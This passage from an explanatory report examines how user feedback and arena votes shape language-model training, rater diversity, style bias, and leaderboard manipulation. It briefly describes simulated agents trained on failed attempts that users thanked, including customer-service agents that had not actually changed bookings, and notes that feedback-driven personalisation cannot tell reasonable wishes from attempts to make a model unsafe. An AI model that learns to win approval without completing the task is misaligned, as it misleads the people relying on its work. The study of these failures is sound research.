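Choosing conversations with feedback contributed to the gains. With the same number of randomly selected WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score rose to only 50.7, and its maths and coding score fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Imitating the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, did not produce the gains. Training Qwen3-4B to do so lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

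The method has a weakness when the aim is to improve a model for everyone, because it also trains the model on personal wishes, such as a vegan's correction to a pasta recipe. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' filter, which keeps only comments that apply to everyone, could remove many of these.

The same behaviour is useful in a model that serves one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual answers, and after 50 interactions an AI judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. But the method can't distinguish a reasonable wish from an attempt to make the model unsafe, so a developer would need separate safeguards.

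### What carries over to small open projects

A small project can't repeat Meta's heart experiment. Suppose a university server has 2,000 users who each receive ten answers a day. If 0.1% of answers got a heart, the university would collect 20 hearts a day and need almost 14 years to reach 100,000. It would also struggle to measure any improvement. With 100,000 answers from each of two versions of a model, a 28% increase in hearts would mean about 128 instead of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of Meta's training runs also used 256 high-end processors for one to two days.

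How often users give feedback depends on the interface, however. A visible thumb icon may attract more responses than a heart that appears only after a long press, and the French government's arena collected about four votes for every ten prompts by asking visitors to choose between answers. Small projects that need ratings should therefore ask for them, even if they do so after only a sample of answers.

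Having only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers, rather than comparisons between answers, need not be a serious obstacle in itself. Han and colleagues took an open preference dataset, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. But paid annotators made the original choices, so this result, like the tests of KTO, is weaker evidence about ratings from ordinary users.

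Feedback can also go out of date quickly. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 predicted about 73% of the choices in September's batch but only 57% in October's. In another test, prompts from the latest model's conversations led to 10.6% deeper engagement than prompts from older versions. Preferences about fictional characters may change faster than preferences about practical topics such as recipes, but the results are a reason for open projects to collect some new feedback on the model they are training instead of relying entirely on old public logs.

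Noisy labels are less of a problem for training than for testing. The same team found that one annotator's label per comparison trained a reward model about as well as labels on which three annotators agreed. When the team tested the reward models on single labels, training appeared to have hardly improved accuracy, but on comparisons with unanimous labels, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. A project with little money could use single ratings for training and pay several people to judge each comparison in a small test set.

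Small models can also get worse when users are polite about failed attempts. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked for simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve of. The whole process ran on a single graphics processor. In one shopping experiment, three of five models stopped buying anything after the first night because they had trained on failed attempts for which shoppers had thanked them. A stricter system first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it kept four of five models close to the best possible results for two weeks. However, it accepted only about two examples a day, and by day 60 those models had lost most of their gains.

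In a customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had actually changed their booking or order. They often thanked it anyway, and 80% of the conversations accepted for training were failures. The percentages may not apply to real chats, because the users were simulated and the models were tiny, but real users can also be unable to check an answer when they respond to it. For example, a baker who asks a model for advice can tell at once whether the explanation is clear, but has to bake another loaf to find out whether it was right.

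Each signal therefore suits a different use. Thumbs and hearts can help a developer choose a tone or notice an unpopular update, if there are enough of them. Follow-up messages are better for training a model to follow instructions and correct mistakes, and a modest project could collect as many conversations as the 14,000 that Kleine Buening and colleagues used. For facts, code and completed tasks, a small project should rely on checking the result where it can, such as by running the code. A university could also ask the baker a week later whether the next loaf rose.

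## What do votes measure besides the quality of an answer?

A voter may choose an answer because of its layout or length, or because of an impression that would be different tomorrow. On a public arena, a voter may also be trying to push a favourite model up the ranking. A developer who treats every vote as a judgment of quality also trains the model on these other influences.

### Bold text, length and vocabulary

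The most detailed evidence on presentation comes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas (who works for compar:IA), Farzana and Benavent analysed 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. They rebuilt the text each user had seen when voting, because 11% of the conversations continued afterwards. They then measured its formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary (the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words).

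Strong models may simply happen to use more bold text. To separate a model's strength from its style, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

Here β is the strength of the model that wrote each answer. Δ_f is the difference between the two answers in feature *f*, measured in standard deviations (a unit of typical spread), and γ_f is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The data can separate β from γ because each model's formatting varies from answer to answer. If Alder beats Birch more often when Alder's answer has more bold text than usual, the estimate of γ for bold rises. Any advantage Alder has regardless of formatting is counted in its β.

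This separation matters a great deal. When the researchers left out the models' identities, one standard deviation more bold text went with 29.1% higher odds of winning. With identities included, the figure was 11.0%. The table shows how the estimates also shrink as the researchers add other features, with identities included throughout:

| Feature | Increase in odds, feature alone | With all formatting features | With length and language too |
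|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | 16.8% |

The estimates shrink because long answers tend to contain more headers, lists and bold text, so much of the association between formatting and winning is shared with length. These figures don't measure the effect of adding bold to an otherwise unchanged answer. They are also modest for any single vote, since 11% higher odds between two equally strong models means winning 52.6% of votes instead of 50%.

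Suppose Alder beats Birch in 60 of 100 votes, which gives odds of 1.5, and Alder's answers average two standard deviations more bold text than Birch's. If each standard deviation raises the odds by 11.0%, the extra bold text accounts for a factor of 1.11², or 1.23. Dividing 1.5 by 1.23 gives odds of 1.22, or about 55 wins in 100, and reduces Alder's lead from 70 Elo points to 34. With the formatting-only estimate of 19.0%, the factor is 1.42 and the lead falls to 10 points. Whether Alder keeps a clear lead therefore depends on which other features the analyst includes.

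Changes of this size can reorder a ranking when many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th by raw votes and first after the site's own adjustment for length and formatting.

It is unclear whether adjusting the ranking for formatting improves it. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less than the raw one with each of seven tests of ability that use no arena votes, though each difference could be due to chance. The adjustment may remove real quality, since a longer answer may win because it is more complete. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer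 ones. That fits a preference for complete answers better than a preference for length itself, but it doesn't prove either. An arena could settle the question by showing users the same text with different formatting.

Until someone does this, a developer should save the exact text on the screen at each vote, because software can measure its style later. The developer can then include style terms when fitting a reward model to the votes and leave them out when scoring new answers. Since this adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, it makes sense to also train a model without it and have people compare the results.

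### Do raters have a preference to express?

Removing the influence of style doesn't help if the rater had no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that raters often don't have one, especially on questions about values. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. An answer with no opinion behind it is called a non-attitude, while a constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out.

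Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored models' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where one person gave the same model's identical answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

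These cases can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of whether anyone could care about a greeting. A simpler explanation for some of the cases is that a plain greeting may have scored poorly next to a warmer one, since PRISM's participants often saw several models' answers side by side.

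In PluriHarms, the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the time, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. For a question about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of people gave ratings that far apart, but the averages for the two wordings were 48 and 49. For a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other. Adding more raters would cancel out the errors in the security example but not remove the effect of wording in the reactor example.

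In the paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The paper counts annotators as inconsistent if their ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, vary widely relative to the overall spread of their ratings. Someone who rates a request for dangerous instructions at 95 and a request for safety advice at 5 could count as inconsistent, although both ratings are sensible.

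The label changes come from simulated panels of five people. Panels from the more consistent half changed 17 labels compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half changed 11. Some labels will therefore probably change whichever people a project removes. Removing a random half would show how many changes are due to chance.

The more consistent half of raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since someone whose ratings are all near 100 has little room to vary. Whatever the cause, filtering for consistency would have removed mostly permissive raters, so a project that does this may be changing whose views it represents. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

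### What repeated questions could reveal

Asking the same raters twice can show whether they disagree with one another or are individually unsure, which a single round of votes can't. If 73 of 100 raters firmly prefer the short answer about bread and the other 27 firmly prefer the long list, everyone will repeat their choice. If all 100 share a weak preference and each chooses the short answer 73% of the time, only about 61% will repeat their choice (0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61).

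Asking raters the same question more than once can also help separate carelessness from difficulty. A careless rater changes answers even when one option is plainly broken, while a careful rater does so mainly when the options are close. Telling a difficult choice from an absent preference is harder, because a rater torn between two good answers and a rater who doesn't care may both switch half the time. A comment box or a "no preference" button would help distinguish them. Repeated questions also can't reveal that one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

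Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their first answer. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, which is more than most volunteers would do. An open project could spread the repeats across its raters and measure the group's consistency instead.

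Ties provide similar information at no extra cost, but developers often discard them, as Zilinskas and colleagues did. Suppose 40 raters prefer Alder's answer, 20 prefer Birch's and 40 call it a tie. Without the ties, Alder wins 67% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry gap is 0.69. Counting each tie as half a win for each gives Alder 60% and a gap of 0.41. Discarding the ties would train the reward model on a stronger preference than the raters expressed. A project should store "both are bad" separately from ties.

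### Unequal access to arena votes

Once a ranking influences which models people use, developers have a reason to optimize directly for votes. In 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters, and it reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

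*The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that the arena's rules favoured large companies. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the arena. The paper found that some companies could test many unreleased versions and make public only the one they chose, and it counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. To show that luck alone could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

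Arena's operators said in their published reply that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a company that can pick the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The operators argue more convincingly that this benefit fades as new votes arrive, and they estimate it at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. They also welcome testing because it helps companies find their best version, but the version that wins the most votes may just have the most appealing style. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions but marks a model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

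The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that proprietary models received 61.4% of it, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, and 8.9% to 41 models whose developers had openly released more than the weights. Arena objected that the share for open models was 40.9%, not 8.8%. But the paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so most of this dispute is about which models count as open. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

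To find out what the data are worth, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters three times on the same amount of data, varying the share from the arena. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, against Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
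| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that the experiment doesn't show a gain on the live arena, because ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge and no human votes. The objection is fair, because although ArenaHard scores closely track arena rankings across existing models, training that raises one may not raise the other as much.

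The experiment is still good evidence that arena data help a model answer arena-style prompts. It is weaker evidence that the data help with nothing else, because few people would expect training on chat to improve results on a multiple-choice knowledge test. It also provides little evidence about the value of the votes, since the researchers trained on examples instead of preferences. Open developers who use arena data should also test their models on requests from their own users.

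### Manipulated votes and the cost of defences

Anyone can vote on an open arena, including people with an interest in the result. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written in cooperation with Chatbot Arena's developers, showed in simulations that hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent targeted voting. The arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used about 100,000 real votes to simulate several kinds of manipulation. They found that choosing a skewed set of prompts or submitting many similar models could also distort a ranking, even if every voter was honest. The difficulty of manipulating an arena grows roughly in proportion to its number of votes.

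Close rankings can be fragile even without manipulation. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can change the order at the top. A narrow lead is therefore weak evidence for a developer choosing a model to build on.

Arenas try to prevent manipulation with logins, limits on each account's activity, tests that block automated voting, and software that looks for suspicious patterns. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend limiting near-identical models and giving groups of prompts, such as those in different languages, equal weight. These measures make manipulation harder but can't stop someone who recruits many real people to vote.

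Some defences could make the feedback less diverse. One detection method assumes that honest users have similar preferences and flags those who differ from the rest, so it could exclude an honest person with unusual tastes. Requiring a login may also put off people who want to stay anonymous, or change what they ask.

Limiting the number of votes per person is safer than automatically deleting suspicious votes, because a limit applies to everyone regardless of their preferences. The public data from compar:IA has no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't apply a limit and had to treat every vote as independent. Their margins of error may therefore be too narrow. A university with user accounts could combine a limit with manual checks of suspicious voting patterns.

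## Whose preferences do the open datasets hold?

Even a careful rater who ignores layout and length gives only one person's judgment. Most developers of open models download one of a few public preference datasets instead of collecting their own, so the people who rated answers for those datasets can influence many models.

Four datasets show the main ways of finding raters. Anthropic paid contract workers to build HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless" (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Volunteers built OpenAssistant (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023, *OpenAssistant Conversations*). PRISM's researchers recruited people from many countries through a site for paid research participants (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Nvidia hired specialists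 through two data companies for HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

| | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant | PRISM | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | No total given; about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data | Over 13,500 volunteers | 1,500 | Over 6,400 |
| Countries | Mainly the US | Not given | 75 countries of birth | 77 countries or regions |
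| Languages | English | 35 | Almost all English | English and 13 others |
| Comparisons | About 162,000 | No total given; volunteers ranked sets of answers | 27,172 sets of scored answers | 40,476 |
| Raters per item | 1 | Usually 3, merged into one ranking | 1 | 3 to 5, reduced to the 3 who agree most |
| Can users of the data tell raters apart? | No | Not in the merged rankings | Yes, and each has a profile | The paper describes no identifiers |

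*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares several datasets and lists 115 raters for HH-RLHF. That figure appears to include only the general workers who answered Anthropic's survey, leaving out 28 regular workers who also answered it. OpenAssistant's total may include volunteers who wrote messages but never ranked any.

If HH-RLHF's 20 most prolific workers supplied 80% of its 162,000 comparisons, they would have averaged about 6,500 choices each, while the median PRISM participant made 19. HH-RLHF doesn't mark which choices came from these workers, so a developer can't cap their influence.

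### How recruitment shapes the pool

Anthropic began with US-based workers who held a "master" qualification on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers then looked at the most prolific workers and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, but did not select people for agreeing with one another or with Anthropic. The regular group grew to about 30 people, roughly half of them hired through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

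The researchers had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but thought their work was considerably worse. They based this on spot checks, not a systematic study, so they had fairly weak evidence for using American raters. Of the 115 general workers who answered the survey, 82% were white, 64% had a degree and none said they were under 25. Just over half were women.

OpenAssistant attracted a different group of contributors. It grew out of the English-speaking open-source machine learning community, and YouTube videos brought in more volunteers. Prominent figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning promoted it, which is why Spanish is its second main language. Volunteers earned points and leaderboard places instead of money.

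Kilcher and colleagues report that 89.1% of OpenAssistant's annotators were male and that their median age was 26. These figures come from 270 replies to a survey announced on the project's Discord server, or about 2% of the 13,500 volunteers. They are a poor estimate for the whole group but may better describe the people who produced most of the data, because active contributors were more likely to reply and a small number of them did much of the work.

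PRISM tried to control the mix of participants. It recruited samples of at least 300 people each in the UK and the US to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, it ran 33 separate national studies so that countries with many available workers wouldn't crowd out the others. The participants still leaned white, Western and educated. Everyone had to speak English and use the recruitment site Prolific, and 84% had already used a language model.

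HelpSteer3's raters were spread unevenly across 77 countries, largely because of the skills Nvidia asked for. About 85% of the raters for general questions were in the US, the UK or Canada, and the share for science questions was similar. These two groups judged nearly three-fifths of the comparisons. Programming tasks required experience in software engineering, and 20% of the raters for those tasks were in India and 15% in Egypt. The multilingual part required fluency in the language of the prompt, and raters in China, South Korea and Taiwan were prominent there. The instructions also ask raters to justify their judgments in English, which probably kept out people who don't speak it.

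Instructions affect how much raters' own preferences shape the data. OpenAssistant told volunteers to put accuracy and helpfulness first and not to rank answers by personal beliefs. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, though it told them that lying isn't helpful. PRISM gave no definition of a good answer. A diverse group of raters following strict guidelines may produce less varied ratings than a smaller group using its own judgment.

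### Different raters choose different models

PRISM is the best of the four for studying how raters differ, because Kirk and colleagues designed it for that purpose. Each participant first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two about something they valued and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model. The dataset links every score to the participant's profile, which is identified by a code name.

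The researchers ranked 21 models using only people who had completed equal numbers of each kind of conversation, then repeated the ranking for particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa.

Some of this movement may be chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, the results varied so much that the ten leading models were hard to separate. Regional groups were also fairly small, since the UK and US samples made up at least 600 of the 1,500 participants. People in different regions may also have asked different questions, and the subject of a conversation affected the ranking. An open model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

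A second test gives stronger evidence, because it repeats the selection many times and so shows how much luck contributes:

1. Draw a group of people from the UK or US sample and give them the power to choose.
2. Pick the model with the highest average score in that group.
3. Measure how well that model suits everyone in the sample, or a part of it such as women and non-binary people.

Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider population liked less. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well.

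In the US sample, 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by 100 representative participants, but the white group's choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the less representative group.

No choice of raters could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model in the US sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice, but most people still preferred another answer. The models date from 2023 and every answer was limited to about 50 words, so the rankings are weak evidence about current systems. The finding that rankings depend on who does the rating is less likely to be out of date.

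### Disagreement that the final label hides

Recruiting varied people helps only if the published data keep their differences. In HelpSteer3, three to five people score each comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). HelpSteer3 then averages only the three scores closest to one another.

Suppose five people compare the short answer about dense bread with the long list. Three give −2, favoring the short answer, and two give 2, favoring the list. Only the three matching scores are kept, so the dataset records a clear preference for the short answer, and the label doesn't reflect the other 40% of raters. If only three people had judged the pair and split two to one with the same scores, the four-point gap would have exceeded the limit of two, and the comparison would have been dropped.

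Wang and colleagues use this filter because large disagreements may mean that a question is too subjective or that someone missed an important flaw. This is reasonable for a programming task, where a rater may overlook a bug, but harder to defend for a question of taste. The filter also raises the reported agreement between raters, a weighted kappa of 0.89, so that figure isn't evidence that they agreed this closely before filtering.

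OpenAssistant merges its volunteers' rankings with a voting method that favors the majority's preferences. If two volunteers rank answer A above answer B and a third ranks B above A, the merged ranking puts A first. A developer who sees only the merged ranking can't tell whether the volunteers disagreed.

MultiPref, which Ferrara and colleagues used to test BA-DPO, keeps each rater's judgments separate. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, by Xu, Santosh and Plank, cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. The analysis found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to plain error. By that estimate, raters differed for legitimate reasons on more than a fifth of the examples. Nvidia first published only average scores for HelpSteer2 but later released the individual ones, which other projects can also do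 if they have kept the original records.

### Four kinds of diversity

People often call a dataset diverse without saying in what respect. At least four things can vary:

- **People:** raters may differ in age, country, beliefs, occupation and taste.
- **Languages:** raters may judge answers in one language or in many.
- **Prompts:** users may ask for code, recipes, comfort or arguments about abortion.
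- **Candidate responses:** the answers on offer may differ in substance, or may all say much the same thing.

Gains in one kind of diversity don't guarantee gains in another. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) built *INDOPREF* without relying on translated English prompts. Native speakers prepared 522 prompts in Indonesian and judged five models' answers to each, producing 4,099 comparisons in a language with more than 200 million speakers. But the researchers acknowledge that they had few raters, from a narrow range of backgrounds, so the dataset adds a language without showing how Indonesians differ among themselves. Similarly, compar:IA supplies a great many French prompts but doesn't record who wrote them.

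HelpSteer3 has many raters and languages, but its prompts are limited. Raters skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and Nvidia removed potentially unsafe material. The programming prompts are all in English. Developers therefore can't use this dataset to learn how a Korean programmer wants a bug explained, or how people in different countries want a model to discuss a diagnosis.

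People from different backgrounds ask about somewhat different things. In PRISM, older participants talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did, and women and non-binary people discussed gender more than men did. Kirk and colleagues tested many links between background and subject and found 11% statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Yet most groups of similar prompts came from a mixture of people. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. Recruiting more widely should therefore broaden the prompts somewhat, but a project that needs opinions on a particular subject still has to ask participants about it.

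PRISM covers a wide range of people and prompts but a narrow range of candidate responses, and recruiting more varied raters wouldn't solve that problem. Suppose someone who has lost a parent wants a reply that draws on their faith. If all four answers offer secular advice, they can only pick the least unsatisfactory one, and the dataset will record a preference for secular advice.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether PRISM's answers could teach such a preference. To imitate a rater with a clear and consistent taste, they replaced the participants' choices with those of an AI judge that picked the answer closer to a particular set of values, such as traditional ones. Models trained on those choices expressed the chosen values better than the original models only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The judge made mistakes, but it did much better with a more varied set of answers,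 so its errors can't explain the failure. PRISM's answers came from 21 models but still didn't differ enough. The same team later released Community Alignment, a dataset built around more varied answers.

### How much human feedback do current open models use?

Human judgments now make up little of the preference data used to train the best-documented open models. The shift began in 2023, when two datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human raters. Ai2 did the same for Tülu 3, which it released with its training data in 2024. GPT-4o scored several answers to each prompt, and the scores determined which answer was labeled as preferred.

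Ai2's Olmo 3, from 2025, relies even less on judgment. Many of its preference pairs combine an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model, and the large model's answer counts as preferred without any comparison. In other pairs, an AI judge chose the preferred answer. Humans made almost none of the preference judgments for either Tülu 3 or Olmo 3. For mathematics and some other tasks, training also rewards answers that pass a software check, which requires neither a human rater nor an AI judge.

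This limits the direct influence of HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and PRISM. A developer who added feedback from PRISM's 1,500 people to a training mix of several hundred thousand AI-labelled pairs might see little change. But whose preferences a model learns still depends partly on human raters, because companies train their AI judges partly on human feedback, and those raters' tastes can pass to every model the judge helps to train. The public knows less about these raters than about OpenAssistant's volunteers. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank, major developers almost stopped reporting on their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

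An AI judge may also represent some users poorly. Wiyono and colleagues asked 12 models to predict which answer their Indonesian raters had preferred, where guessing would be right half the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 74% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 70% of the time with instructions in English and 63% with the same instructions in Indonesian. On translation tasks, it was right only 55% of the time. Stronger models now exist and may do better, and a few raters can't represent all Indonesians. Still, a developer who used one of these judges for Indonesian would have trained on many choices that the raters disagreed with.

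Human datasets retain some influence because developers use them to build judges. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3 that scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model recognises the better answer. Both scores were about ten percentage points higher than those of the best earlier reward models. This is good evidence that the data are useful, but it doesn't isolate the value of human labels, since the earlier models may have differed in other ways. The tests also can't measure whether the reward models reflect the preferences of a wide range of people, because each question has only one correct answer.

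Datasets can also reuse human judgments from other datasets. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, two collections from 2024, combine human and AI labels and include data from HelpSteer2. A developer who trains on such a collection may not notice that part of it reflects one company's raters and guidelines.

If an open project has a limited budget, human raters may be more useful for checking an AI judge than for labelling every training pair. A few hundred people could compare the same answers as the judge, to show whether it agrees with some groups more than others. Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to adjust AI judges to a wider range of raters, which is possible because each score comes with the rater's profile. HH-RLHF has about six times as many comparisons as PRISM has sets of scored answers, but it can't support the same check because it has no rater identifiers or profiles.

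## How does narrow feedback change what a trained model says?

Preference training can make a model almost always give an answer that only a modest majority of raters preferred. If the raters differ from the model's users, most users may not prefer that answer.

Suppose users are evenly split between the short answer about dense bread (A) and the long list of causes (B), but 70% of the raters a project recruits prefer A. The effect on the model follows in three steps:

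1. The Bradley–Terry model fits a 70–30 split with a gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.
2. Training with a penalty weight of β ideally multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β).
3. Because the gap is a logarithm, e^(gap/β) equals (7/3)^(1/β):

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B and β is 0.1, the trained model favours A by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. If β is 1, the odds stay at 7 to 3. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Starting from equal probabilities, the model would write A this often:

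| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The tilt towards A comes from recruitment, and the low β magnifies it. If the raters matched the users, they would be split evenly, and the model would stay at 50% whatever the value of β. Raising β to 1 would stop the magnification but leave the model at 70%, which matches the raters but is 20 points from the users.

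The starting model also affects the result. If it writes B 20 times as often as A, training with a β of 0.1 leaves it favouring A by about 240 to 1, but with a β of 1 it still favours B by about 9 to 1. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) treat the starting model as a source of bias that the penalty passes on even when the reward model is perfect. They also prove that switching to a related measure of distance doesn't remove the bias. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that weak penalties tend to concentrate the model on few answers by design.

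### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of perfect training, but real training usually stops well before that point. Xiao and colleagues think OpenAI has used early stopping partly to limit this kind of bias. Stopping early keeps the model closer to where it started, but it doesn't change the lopsided target that the model is trained toward.

The formula also requires knowing how the whole pool of raters would split on each pair, but most public comparisons have only one vote. A single vote looks unanimous, and no finite score gap fits a unanimous result. Training can still recover something like the 70–30 split if the data contains many similar pairs with mixed results, but a model that memorises individual pairs could become more extreme than the formula predicts.

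Xiao and colleagues tested how much the penalty contributes. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, first with the standard penalty and then with one designed to make the model's answers match the reward model's preferences. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for the Llama model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the OPT model. The standard penalty therefore caused part of the mismatch, but more than half remained with the new one. The figure of 4,800 to 1 is best read as a guide to the direction of the change, not its size.

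### What changes when only the raters change?

A model can stop giving a widely liked answer because the project recruited the wrong raters, because it averaged away a real disagreement, or because nearly all raters prefer familiar text. Recruiting a wider range of raters directly addresses only the first of these causes.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of recruitment. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The answers came from a pool of 1,761 that a single model without safety training wrote in response to prompts about gender. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups, and repeated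 this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| Raters compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 3.4 points better with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points better with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points better with white raters' ratings |

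"Better" here means less toxic or more emotionally aware by the study's own measure, which some of the groups might not accept. Conservative and Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than the other groups did, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less.

The experiment shows that the choice of raters can alter a model even when the prompts and answers come from the same pool. But the differences are modest. Chance may have contributed to them, because each person rated only five answers and two groups would not have rated exactly the same ones. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A developer therefore can't learn what a missing group wants by adding a few of its members.

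### Averaging a real disagreement

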